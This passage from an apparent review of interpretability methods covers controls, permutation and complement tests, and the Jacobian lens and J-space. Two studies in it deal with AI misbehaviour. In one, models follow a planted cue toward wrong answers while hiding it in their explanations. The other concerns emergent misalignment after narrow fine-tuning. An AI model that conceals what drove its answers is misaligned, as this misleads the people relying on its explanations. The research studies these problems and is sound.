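| Success on held-out tasks | Overfitting and circular evidence | The effect disappears on tasks that played no part in the search |
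| An effect beyond fair controls | Any similar edit or search would do the same | Matched controls have about the same effect |
| A test of the complement | The rest of the activation does the same job | The model does the task just as well without the subspace |
| A dissociation | General damage to the model | Equally hard, unrelated tasks suffer as much |
| A role predicted in advance | An explanation fitted to the results afterwards | The predicted effect is absent, or appears where it should not |

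### A definition that others can compute

A usable definition specifies the layer, the texts, the formula and every threshold. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives a formula for the J-lens, so Wang and Reid (2026) could compute it for three other models in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*. The J-space also requires a limit on how many J-lens vectors can be active at once. The original paper describes this limit as somewhat arbitrary, so a claim about the J-space should hold for a range of limits.

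Researchers can use the same formula and still measure different things. Wang and Reid got two of their results using only the eight highest-ranked tokens, and neither held up when they used the original study's inventory of active concepts. In another of their tests, removing one direction had no effect, but removing ten did.

### Stability

Researchers have studied stability closely for circuits, which are small sets of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks that seem to perform a task. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeated a circuit search on 100 datasets drawn at random with replacement from the original examples. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. The average overlap was 0.56, so two circuits of 25 connections each would typically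 share about 18. When they paraphrased the prompts instead, the overlap was 0.80.

Some of this instability comes from the model. In GPT-2 Small, the exact effect of a connection varied between inputs, often with a standard deviation of about half its mean. When the effect was estimated with a common fast approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, some search settings produced circuits whose overlap with the median circuit was below 0.1. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamplings. *Certified Circuits* (2026) offers a stronger guarantee because its method produces circuits that provably stay the same under limited changes to the dataset.

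No single overlap threshold would work for all subspaces, because larger subspaces overlap more by chance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared the subspaces spanned by clusters of latents from SAEs trained with five different seeds. The average squared cosine was 0.68 in GPT-2 and 0.46 in Gemma 2 9B. The GPT-2 cluster spanned 455 of the stream's 768 dimensions, so random subspaces of the same size would score 0.59. The corresponding chance score for Gemma was 0.12. The Gemma result is therefore better evidence that a subspace is stable across seeds, even though its score is lower.

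### Held-out tests and circular evidence

Suppose a researcher records 10,000 latents on 100 texts, and none of them is related to sarcasm. By chance, their correlations with a "sarcastic" label will have a standard deviation of about 0.1, and the latent with the highest correlation will reach about 0.38. Citing that figure as evidence that the latent tracks sarcasm would be circular, because the researcher chose the latent for its high correlation. On new texts, the correlation would fall to around zero.

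The standard remedy is to search on one set of examples and test on another. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) used 500 pairs of sentences to find the top 1% of units for a grammatical rule, then ablated those units and tested the model on another 500 pairs. With mean ablation, accuracy fell by an average of 7.88%, but ablating random units also lowered it by 5.82%. Most of the drop in this version of the experiment was not specific to the selected units.

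Testing a subspace on new sentences of the same kind can't show that it works beyond one type of question. If researchers claim that several tasks share a subspace, they should find it on some of the tasks and test it on others.

The choice of layer can introduce the same circularity. If researchers try an intervention at 40 layers and report the one where it works, they have searched for the result. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, avoids this by dividing the data into three parts: one for developing a method, one for fixing choices such as the layer, and one for a single final test. The layer must be fixed before anyone looks at the effect of the intervention. If a method fails the final test, researchers can't test a replacement on the same data, because trying methods until one passes is also a search.

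Held-out data does not remove every kind of circularity. If researchers select directions because they promote words in the model's output, those directions will also promote words on new texts, but this result follows from how they were selected. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* selected its representations for being verbalizable and then tested them for other properties, such as a role in reasoning. Only the findings about those other properties can count as discoveries, and even they can partly follow from the selection, because directions with a strong effect on the output are likely to outperform random directions in almost any test that measures the output. A fair control would use directions with a similarly strong effect on the output.

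### Why random directions are a weak control

In a residual stream with 4,000 dimensions, a random 20-dimensional subspace holds on average 20/4,000, or 0.5%, of the variance in activations. Activations vary more in some directions than in others, so a candidate subspace of the same size might hold 10%. Mean-ablating the candidate would then remove 20 times as much variance as mean-ablating a random subspace, and would move a typical activation about 4.5 times as far (the square root of 20). For this reason alone, ablating the candidate could do more damage.

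*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) shows how easily a candidate can beat random subspaces. Nadaf compared activations in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct when the prompt described the speaker as reckless and when it described the speaker as careful. This gave a four-dimensional "persona" subspace for each of four unrelated domains. These subspaces had an average overlap of 0.513, which is 657 times the 0.00078 expected for random subspaces. But subspaces for writing style, found in the same way, overlapped even more, at 0.801, so high overlap between domains is not special to personas. More informatively, the shared persona subspace overlapped the shared style subspace by only 0.182, which suggests that the two are mostly distinct.

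### Types of matched control

Each type of control keeps some properties of the candidate the same and changes others.

| Control | What it keeps the same | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | Number of dimensions | Variance and size of the edit |
| Directions matched to the activations' covariance | Number of dimensions and the tendency to point where activations vary most | Exact variance and size of the edit |
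| Equal-norm perturbations | Distance the activation moves | Whether activations normally vary in that direction |
| Rotated copies of the same vectors | Number of vectors, their lengths and the angles between them | How the vectors line up with high-variance directions |
| Untrained models | Architecture, texts and search method | Everything the model learned |
| Scrambled labels | Texts, model and search method | Size of the edit |

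To match the covariance, researchers draw random vectors from a normal distribution with the same covariance matrix as the activations. These vectors tend to point where activations vary most, as many candidate directions do. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) shows why this matters. Removing subspaces associated with a text's language made an existing language classifier much less accurate, while removing a random subspace of the same dimension left its accuracy at 100%. But in three of the models, removing the activations' top principal components, which were found without language labels, also made the classifier much less accurate. The drop therefore did not show that the original subspaces were specific to language.

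Equal-norm controls test whether the size of an edit explains its effect. *DV-Lens* (2026), which edits a model's weights to target concepts, paired each edit with a random one of the same norm. The targeted edits succeeded 30.82% of the time and the random ones 3.13%. Each comparison used one random edit, so the result doesn't show how much the random success rate varies. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), which studies a vision model, preserves more of the original edit than its norm. One of its controls flips signs, which keeps the magnitude in each channel but removes the edit's relation to what the block computed.

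Randomly rotated copies are useful controls for a large set of overlapping vectors, such as an SAE dictionary or the J-lens vectors. The rotation preserves the angles between the vectors, so a sparse search over the copy selects from vectors that overlap just as much. For a single linear subspace, a random rotation has no advantage over drawing a random subspace of the same dimension, because the two are equivalent.

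Comparisons with untrained models show how much of a result comes from the texts and the method, for probes as well as SAEs. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using activations from BERT. At every layer, the probes did much better than guessing, but not significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. When the researchers tested for parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies. The other layers may still encode parts of speech, but much of that information is already in the token embeddings.

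### Scrambled labels

The idea behind scrambled labels appeared earlier in research on probes, in the control tasks that Hewitt and Liang introduced in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). For a probe that predicts parts of speech, the control task gives each word a random tag, so the probe can succeed only by memorising the tags. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If it scores 95% on parts of speech and 90% on random tags, its selectivity is only 5 percentage points, and its high accuracy is weak evidence about what the model represents. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents selectivity as a way to evaluate probes.

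Pimentel and colleagues objected in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that the control task is too different from the real one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same tag. A probe that memorises a tag for each word can therefore get the best possible score on the control task, but not on the real one.

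Eftekharizadeh scrambled the labels to test an intervention. Models answered multiple-choice questions that included a sentence such as "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X was wrong. In three models, this cue raised the rate of choosing X by 64–68 percentage points, but the models rarely mentioned it when asked to explain their answers. Eftekharizadeh wanted to find out whether the computation behind the explanation still used the cue.

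In one model, Eftekharizadeh found a direction that predicted the cue with R² = 0.95. For all three random seeds, intervening on it changed the model's predictions at the explanation stage more than intervening on a random direction with matched geometry. But a direction found by the same procedure with scrambled cue labels produced 61–76% of the effect, with edits of comparable size. Most of the effect therefore didn't depend on which cue the model had seen. Comparing against random directions alone would not have shown this.

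Eftekharizadeh also recommends measuring the size of the edit each intervention makes. Two directions can both have length 1, but if activations have a component of 5 along one and 0.5 along the other, projecting out the first makes an edit ten times as large. A fourth model passed the scrambled-label test on one measure, but the edits differed in size, so the result is ambiguous.

### When the control does not work

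A covariance-matched control can also be too strict. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measures how much of a direction lies in a subspace by the length of its projection, which is 1 if the direction lies entirely inside. In Qwen2.5-7B, one coordinate accounted for 59% of the variance, so nearly all the covariance-matched random directions pointed along it. The 95th percentile of their projection lengths onto a subspace for moral concepts was 0.92, so a real effect could score only slightly higher. Rescaling every coordinate to have the same variance largely fixed this.

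Positive controls, for which researchers already know the right answer, can reveal such failures. In OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, Reblitz-Richardson projected directions known to represent moral concepts onto the span of similar directions. Just before the model's answer, the projections were 0.40–0.47, below the 95th percentile of 0.557 for covariance-matched random directions. Because the test missed these known moral directions, a low score for another direction does not show that it lies outside the moral subspace. The test failed because the activations effectively occupied only about 15 dimensions, so even unrelated directions overlapped.

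### Permutation tests

One way to summarise a comparison is to count how many controls do at least as well as the candidate. If c of B controls do so, the permutation p-value is

(c + 1) / (B + 1)

If nothing distinguished a candidate from its 200 controls, each of the 201 subspaces would be equally likely to rank first, so the candidate would beat every control with probability 1/201, or about 0.5%. Adding 1 to both c and B counts the candidate among the possible outcomes and keeps the p-value above zero. With only 20 controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 4.8%.

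A small p-value can't make up for poorly matched controls, because a candidate that has a larger effect than 200 weak controls also gets a p-value of 1/201. The p-value also doesn't measure the size of the effect. If every control lowers accuracy by 6.0%, a candidate that lowers it by 6.1% gets the same p-value as one that lowers it by 50%.

Testing many subspaces also makes false positives more likely. If a researcher tests 50 independent subspaces that all have no effect, there is a 22% chance that at least one will reach a p-value of 1/201. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.1% for 50 tests. Reaching that threshold requires at least 999 controls per subspace.

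The controls should also go through the same selection as the candidate. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) randomly swaps the labels within matched pairs of inputs and repeats the whole search for important components, doing this 99 times. In the one case where this test was possible, the real labels gave a better result than all 99 sets of swapped labels (p = 0.01). The paper notes that this does not prove that the mechanism is unique or that its description is correct.

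### Testing the complement

The complement is everything in the activation outside the candidate subspace. If it contains the same information as the candidate, the model may not need the candidate. *Beyond Accuracy* removed the language subspaces and found that new classifiers could still identify the language, so the subspaces didn't contain all the information about language. This doesn't show that the model uses the language information in the complement.

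A stronger test checks whether the complement can still do the task. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues developed such a test for circuits in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024). After removing a circuit, they checked whether the remaining network's scores on individual examples were still related to the full model's scores. If so, the circuit is missing something relevant to the task. They also tested whether the circuit alone performed as well as the full model and whether every connection in it was necessary.

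Two circuits built into models by hand passed all three tests. None of four circuits discovered in trained transformers performed as well on its own as the full model, and only one passed the complement test. The name-task circuit in GPT-2 Small, which predicts "Mary" in the sentence about Mary and John, failed all three. Removing about 20% of its connections had little effect on how well it matched the model.

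Removing any of the four circuits still did significantly more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model, so the circuits are not arbitrary. But when Shi and colleagues drew the random circuits from the whole model, the circuit for completing Python documentation no longer passed the test. The two comparisons test different things, because random circuits drawn from the whole model can contain parts of the candidate circuit.

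A circuit passes the complement test if the researchers detect no relationship between the scores, so it can pass because they collected too little data. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. A subspace study could reduce this risk by first deciding how much remaining performance would matter, then collecting enough data to detect it.

### Dissociations between tasks

An ablation can affect one task more than another because the first is more fragile. Suppose the correct answer leads by 5 logits on a grammar task and by 1 on a reasoning task. General damage that lowers every lead by 2 logits leaves the grammar answers correct and makes the reasoning answers wrong, even though the subspace has no special role in reasoning. A convincing dissociation therefore needs tasks of similar difficulty. Finding a second subspace whose ablation has the opposite effect also helps,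 because general damage would not explain that pattern.

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) comes closer to this design. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes corrects itself after researchers steer it away from a good answer, and the paper identified 26 SAE latents linked to this self-correction. Ablating these latents reduced self-correction. Ablating three sets of 26 random latents that were active about as often and as strongly did not reduce it, although the effects on the quality of the first attempt were similar. General damage to the answers is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

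Nadaf did not find such a dissociation in the main experiment, on emergent misalignment. Projecting out the persona subspace throughout training on narrow examples of bad behaviour reduced broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while projecting out a random subspace of the same dimension had no effect. But projecting out the persona subspace also eliminated the narrow behaviour the model was supposed to learn. The intervention may have prevented the model from learning the examples, rather than stopping it from generalizing what it learned. Nadaf reports this as a limitation.

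When removing a subspace seems to improve performance on a task, researchers also need to check for side effects on that task. In *Beyond Accuracy*, removing language subspaces sometimes improved accuracy on maths problems, but the model had usually stopped answering in the requested language in those cases, so the improvement was not good evidence that the language subspace had been interfering with mathematical reasoning.

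### Predicting the role

A claim about a component's function should predict the specific effects of changing that component, not just a drop in performance. If a subspace stores the running total in a sum, replacing a total of 14 with 24 should raise the final answer by 10. It should not change which number the model adds next or the language of its answer. Hu and colleagues, as described earlier, ask researchers to state such predictions in advance. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) likewise includes testable predictions among its conditions for a valid mechanistic explanation.

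*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* predicted that if a model reasons using representations of things it might say, then training it to say something in one situation should affect its reasoning in another. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, and ablating the new J-space representations largely reversed the improvement. Learning from ethical text might improve behaviour for other reasons, so the ablation is more specific evidence than the improvement alone.

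A failed prediction is evidence against the proposed role, but the subspace may have a different one. Eftekharizadeh concludes from the failed tests only that the models' use of the cue was "not established". The models might still use the cue through a different subspace or a non-linear representation.

### More than one explanation can fit

Even a perfect score on these tests may not identify a unique mechanism. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. Each of these circuits had, on average, 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates. They also tested two candidate algorithms by swapping internal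 values between inputs. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match their variables to the network's neurons.

Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Language models learn many tasks, so they may be more constrained than the toy networks, but nobody can check every circuit in a language model.

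More varied interventions can rule out some explanations. Suppose two components, A and B, both copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. Keeping A and setting B to 0 reproduces the output, and so does keeping B and setting A to 0. These tests don't show whether the circuit is A, B or both. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output, so A matters. The same test shows that B matters too, which leaves only the explanation that includes both. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses this example to argue that researchers should report all the explanations that fit, rather than choosing one arbitrarily.

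If researchers say that a particular subspace performs a particular function, an equally good explanation that uses a different subspace weakens their claim. Explanations used for other purposes may not need to be unique. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it predicts a model's behaviour or helps people control it. Physics also has equivalent descriptions, such as the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the same motion in different terms.

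### Are these standards too strict?

Exploratory research needs more freedom than these checks allow. Its purpose is to find hypotheses worth testing, and requiring a dissociation for every promising latent would greatly slow that search. Strict tests can also reject useful findings. For example, the name-task circuit failed all three of Shi and colleagues' strict tests but was still much better than a random circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explicitly exempts exploratory work from its framework.

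The recommendations for confirmatory work are less demanding than they might seem. Méloux and colleagues point out that rotations and shuffled labels don't require retraining the model, and that resampling can reuse stored activations. They also argue that practically useful methods still need controls, because a method can appear useful by chance.

The evidence needed depends on the claim. A direction used to detect harmful requests mainly has to work on new requests, whether or not the model itself uses that direction. A direction used to steer behaviour also needs tests for side effects. Only the claim that a subspace is a functional component requires all seven checks, and researchers can call the subspace a candidate until they have run them.

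## What is the J-space, and how does it relate to SAE features?

The J-space is a candidate of this kind, although it isn't a linear subspace. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues looked for the representations that a model could put into words, whether or not it is about to. Researchers train an SAE on activations and then work out what each latent means, whereas Gurnee and colleagues started from the vocabulary. For every token, they looked for the direction in the residual stream that makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. Most of their results are for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and their layer numbers give depth as a percentage, so layer 38 is 38% of the way through the model.

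### The Jacobian lens

Adding a small vector δ to the activation h at one layer and one token position slightly changes the final-layer activations at that position and all later ones. If δ is small enough, the change at each of these positions is approximately Jδ, where J is a matrix called the Jacobian for that position. The entry in row i and column j of J is the rate at which coordinate i of the final-layer activation changes with coordinate j of h.

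The Jacobian for a single text mixes a direction's usual effect with its effect in that text alone. To isolate the usual effect, Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The average covers every position t in each text and every position t′ from t onwards. It gives one matrix per layer, and the Jacobian lens (J-lens) uses this matrix in place of all the remaining layers:

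lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

Here norm is the model's final normalisation and W_U is the unembedding matrix. The result is a score for every token, and the highest-scoring tokens serve as a description of the activation.

In the first section's two-token example, the logit for "cat" is the first coordinate of the final vector and the logit for "dog" is the second. Suppose an earlier layer stores them in the opposite order. The Jacobian has rows (0, 1) and (1, 2) in one text, and rows (0, 1) and (1, −2) in another. Raising the second coordinate of h raises "cat" in both texts, but it raises "dog" in the first and lowers it in the second. The average Jacobian has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), because the second coordinate's effects on "dog" cancel. For h = (1, 3), the J-lens gives "cat" a score of 3 and "dog" a score of 1, ignoring normalisation.

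Each row of W_U J_ℓ is the J-lens vector for one token. Here, the vectors are (0, 1) for "cat" and (1, 0) for "dog". A token's score is the dot product of its J-lens vector with h. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) shows that the final normalisation divides all the scores by the same number, which doesn't affect their order. But the normalisation also multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, which has to be included in the vectors.

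A backward pass from one coordinate of the final activations gives one row of the matrix, so each text needs as many backward passes as the stream has dimensions. The study's pseudocode and the definition in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) both add up the effects on later positions instead of averaging them. If all texts have the same length and every pair of positions counts equally, the sum and the average differ only by a constant factor, which normalisation removes. For Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues measured effects on the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes added noise. Their results changed little with such choices, and even a lens made from 10 texts worked better than two older lenses.

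### What the average favours

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) show in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that, for a direction v of length 1, the length of its average effect J_ℓ v is the product of three numbers: the average size of v's effects, their consistency across later positions, and their consistency across texts. In the example, the direction (0, 1) has the effects (1, 2) and (1, −2), each with a length of 2.24. Their average, (1, 0), has a length of only 1, so the consistency across texts is 1/2.24, or 0.45. The direction (1, 0) has the same effect in both texts, so its consistency is 1. The average effects of the two directions are equally long, although the individual effects of (0, 1) are more than twice as long as those of (1, 0).

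None of the three numbers depends on how much activations vary along v. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction favoured by the J-lens can account for an arbitrarily small or large share of the variance. A small share is therefore not evidence that the lens has failed or that it has found something special.

A few pairs of positions dominate the average. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, measured the squared size of the Jacobian for each pair and found that a small fraction accounted for most of the total. Many of these pairs linked a position to itself or to a nearby one. Others involved a few positions that affected many later ones or were affected by many earlier ones. Building the lens from only the 10–20% of positions with the largest Jacobians made it better at recovering intermediate concepts.

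### Comparison with the logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the final normalisation and W_U directly to an earlier activation. This is the same as setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix, and it assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates. In the example above, it would give "dog" for (1, 3). The tuned lens allows for different coordinates by using a linear map and a constant vector for each layer, trained so that the lens's output matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible.

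One of the study's prompts required the model to infer "Mars" and then answer "red". The J-lens gave "color", "Mars" and "red" at successively later layers. The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red", but before layer 58 it produced fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 on, with "Mars" only at lower ranks.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt had a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. A concept counted as recovered at k if it was among the lens's top k tokens at any layer. They combined the results for different values of k into one score, which is 1 if the concept always ranks first. The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for multi-step factual questions and word associations, but substantial for multilingual prompts, arithmetic,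 poetry and misspelled words. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on the association and poetry prompts. On those prompts, the researchers applied the lenses at a full stop or a line break, where the next-token prediction reveals little about the intermediate concept.

The order was reversed for next-token prediction, with the J-lens doing worst through most of the model. In early layers, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from its constant vector, which doesn't depend on the activation, so it predicted well there without using much information from the activation.

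Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind built a J-lens for the open model Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 texts. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, he reports that he replicated the multilingual and misspelling results but not the poetry and arithmetic results, possibly because of experimental error or the model's weaker abilities. He also reports that the J-lens does only slightly better than the logit lens on the original study's tests when it is limited to effects on the current position, so most of its advantage comes from including effects on later tokens. This makes sense for stored knowledge, since a model is unlikely to output "basketball" immediately after "Michael Jordan" but may well do so later.

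### Why not use regression?

The tuned lens and the J-lens both replace the later layers with a linear map, which the tuned lens fits by regression and the J-lens derives from a Jacobian. Nanda explains that a regression also picks up ideas that later layers will compute from the current ones, because the two sets of ideas occur together in the training texts. A Jacobian describes the effect of an infinitesimal change, which is too small to trigger much further computation.

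For example, suppose one coordinate of h is always close to −1 or 1, and later layers round it to exactly −1 or 1 with a steep step at zero. The best linear fit from input to output has a slope of about 1. But the step is flat near −1 and 1, so the Jacobian is close to 0 at every data point, and so is the average. The J-lens is meant to leave out the later computation, but here it also misses a coordinate that determines the output.

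Yan and colleagues use Stein's lemma to show that the average Jacobian equals the least-squares slope if the activations follow a normal distribution. Ostrow and colleagues object that transformer activations are far from normally distributed, since a few coordinates take extreme values. In Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that the J-lens approximated the final activations less accurately in layers further from the output. This is one possible reason why the J-lens produces mostly noise in early layers.

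### From vectors to a space

A model's vocabulary contains many more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, and the J-lens vectors usually span the whole stream. Their linear span would therefore be a useless definition of the J-space, for the reason described earlier as the span trap. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of points that equal

c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_k v_k

where v₁ to v_k are any k J-lens vectors at that layer and none of the weights c is negative. For two vectors, the possible sums fill a flat wedge between them. For k vectors they fill a k-dimensional cone, and the J-space is the union of the cones for every possible choice of k vectors. The study usually sets k to 25 or less.

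An activation's J-space component is the nearest point in this set, and the rest of the activation is its non-J-space component. The study approximates the nearest point using gradient pursuit, which can select different tokens from the highest-scoring ones. If "ocean" and "sea" have similar vectors, both will score highly on an activation that contains either, but gradient pursuit may select only one.

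### Cones or full spans?

The study's appendix describes a union of cones in words, but the formula beside it is

F = union of span{vᵢ : i in S}, over all sets S of k tokens

A span allows negative weights, so this formula defines a larger set. The difference is easy to see in two dimensions, with the J-lens vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) and k = 1:

| Activation | Nearest point using cones | Nearest point using spans |
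|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| (−3, 1) | (0, 1) | (−3, 0) |
| (−3, −1) | (0, 0) | (−3, 0) |

In the second row, the J-space component holds 10% of the activation's squared length with cones and 90% with spans. If the first vector belongs to "spider", an activation that makes the model less likely to say "spider" lies mostly in the J-space with spans but not with cones. The weights on 25 independent vectors can have 2²⁵ (about 34 million) combinations of positive and negative signs, and a cone allows only the one in which all are positive.

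The experiments search for non-negative weights, so the reported sizes are for cones. The formula uses projection onto a span instead, which would give a J-space component at least as large. The appendix also projects onto a span to calculate the distance from an activation to the J-space, which can underestimate the distance if the projection needs negative weights.

The appendix uses these distances to compare two candidate spaces, such as J-spaces built with different lenses. It takes the root mean square, over many activations, of the difference between each activation's distances to the two spaces. This measure can be small even if the spaces have little in common. For example, the activation (1, 1) is at a distance of 1 from both the horizontal and the vertical axis, so if all activations lay along that diagonal, the measure would be zero for these two perpendicular lines. This matters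 in practice because the J-space component is small, so two unrelated spaces could leave similar amounts of most activations unexplained.

### How much does the J-space hold?

To count the active J-lens vectors, Gurnee and colleagues added vectors to the sum one at a time and measured how much each improved the reconstruction of the activation. They did the same with an equally large set of random directions, and stopped counting when the next J-lens vector improved the reconstruction less than the next random one. The count was near zero in the first third of the layers and then levelled off at a median of about 25.

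With that many vectors, the J-space component explained at most 10% more of the activations' variance than the random control did. The total share that the vectors can reconstruct may be higher, because the 10% limit applies only to the excess over chance. The J-space share is similar for vectors that represent individual concepts. The researchers computed each concept's vector by averaging the activations that followed the request "Tell me about" the concept and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. The J-space component contained a median of 6–7% of these vectors' variance.

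The random set has the same number of vectors as the J-lens set, but does not match their variance or the angles between them. It may be too weak a control if J-lens vectors tend to lie along high-variance directions, or too strong if they cluster in part of the residual stream, because random directions would then cover the space better. A randomly rotated copy of the J-lens vectors, which the study uses in another experiment, would match the angles but not the variance.

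Several of the 25 vectors can relate to a single idea. After reading only the word "shark" in a list, the model had "whale", "fish", "ocean" and "submarine" among its top J-lens tokens. The researchers also gave the model lists of 80 words and counted a word as present if it reached the top 25 at any layer in the middle band. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present at any given comma, and only one or two at any single layer. When the words belonged to one category, nearly all 80 were present once the model had read the first few, including words it had not yet read. The J-space seemed to represent the category through its members. Dehaene and Naccache suggest in their commentary that the 25 vectors may describe several aspects of a single "state of mind".

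### In which layers?

Gurnee and colleagues place the working part of the J-space between about layer 38 and layer 92. Several properties of the J-lens change near these limits. Before layer 38, its scores are spread over the vocabulary much as random scores would be. Between the limits, a few tokens stand out, and the top token stays the same across neighbouring positions more often than it does when the positions are shuffled. After layer 92, the top token usually matches the model's next output. The researchers call these last layers "motor" layers because they prepare the output.

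They also used centred kernel alignment (CKA) to compare the similarities among J-lens vectors at each pair of layers. The comparison divided the model into early, middle and late blocks, though they note that sampling only 25 layers makes the boundaries look sharper than they are. But in Qwen 3.6 27B, Nanda found two or three overlapping bands in the middle.

The early boundary could be an artefact, because the J-lens approximates early layers poorly. Gurnee and colleagues checked this with a test that doesn't use the lens. They replaced a country's name in a sentence with a weighted mixture of two countries' embeddings, and measured where the resulting activation fell on the line between the activations for the two pure cases. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly along this line as the mixture changed. From about layer 38, it stayed near one country until the mixture reached a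 threshold, then switched abruptly to the other. The model does change in some way at this depth, but the test can't show that earlier layers contain nothing the model could put into words.

The boundaries may be less sharp in other kinds of model. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) studies Ouro, which passes its activations through the same layers four times. The paper counts how often J-lens vectors for selected concepts were among the search's first 25 and had a large enough weight. In the fourth pass, this happened 22.3 times per layer inside the middle band and 16.6 times outside it. These counts cover selected concepts over many positions, so they aren't comparable with the 25 vectors in Sonnet 4.5, but they show that J-lens content can be common outside the band too.

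### Which SAE latents lie in the J-space?

If the residual stream is a sum of sparse features, J-lens vectors might be the subset of feature directions that correspond to tokens. Gurnee and colleagues tested how many SAE latents belong to such a subset by applying the J-lens to each latent's decoder direction. This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. They then measured how sharply the scores peak using excess kurtosis:

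κ = average of ((s − m)/σ)⁴ − 3

where s is a token's score, and m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the scores. For a normal distribution, κ is 0. If 10 tokens in a vocabulary of 100,000 score 20 and the rest follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, κ rises to about 14.6. A high κ therefore means that the latent's direction aligns unusually strongly with a few J-lens vectors.

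Most of the 1 million latents of an SAE at layer 50 had a low κ, with a long tail of higher values. These values were compared with those for random directions that had a matching covariance, which is a stricter control than the one for the count of 25.

A latent can also have a high κ because it makes the model output a particular word next. The researchers excluded these "motor" latents. They counted a latent as motor if, in the texts that activated it most strongly, the actual next token was among its top 10 J-lens tokens more than 10% of the time. They then repeated the analysis at other layers. The share of the dictionary made up of non-motor latents above the kurtosis baseline began to rise near the start of the middle band and peaked at about 15%.

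| Description of the latent | κ | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric constraints and ranges | 20.9 | In the J-space |
| First digit of a page range in a citation | 0.5 | Outside |
| Loop variable in a loop that counts down | 0.3 | Outside |
| Section headings in academic papers | 0.3 | Outside |

The first latent's top tokens were forms of "limit" in several languages, but it was active on phrases such as "strictly positive", where the model was not about to write "limit". Most latents with a low κ tracked grammar, formatting or similar details, and their top tokens were unrelated to their apparent meaning. Latents in the J-space were more strongly active than average, but in the second half of the band they were active less often.

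Kurtosis is only an indirect test of whether a latent lies in the J-space. Because kurtosis uses fourth powers, large negative scores raise κ as much as equally large positive ones, so a latent that strongly suppresses a few words also gets a high κ. Such a latent would fit the span definition but not the cone definition. A latent can also have a high κ when only a small part of its direction lies along J-lens vectors, as long as the rest spreads its scores evenly over the vocabulary.

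The 15% also depends on the SAE. A larger dictionary may split one latent into many specific ones, and latents inside the J-space may split at a different rate from those outside it. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a single SAE latent may combine parts inside and outside the J-space. For example, a latent for French text might combine the nameable concept "French" with spelling details that the model uses only to continue the passage. The 15% is best read as rough evidence that most of this SAE's latents lie outside the J-space.

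J-lens vectors need no SAE training, and each one comes with a label. SAE latents can represent concepts that can't be named with a single token, though Nanda expects them to include many more unimportant concepts. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) combines the two methods. It uses the average Jacobian to find directions that strongly affect later layers, and reshapes the activations accordingly before training an SAE on them.

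### Concepts longer than one token

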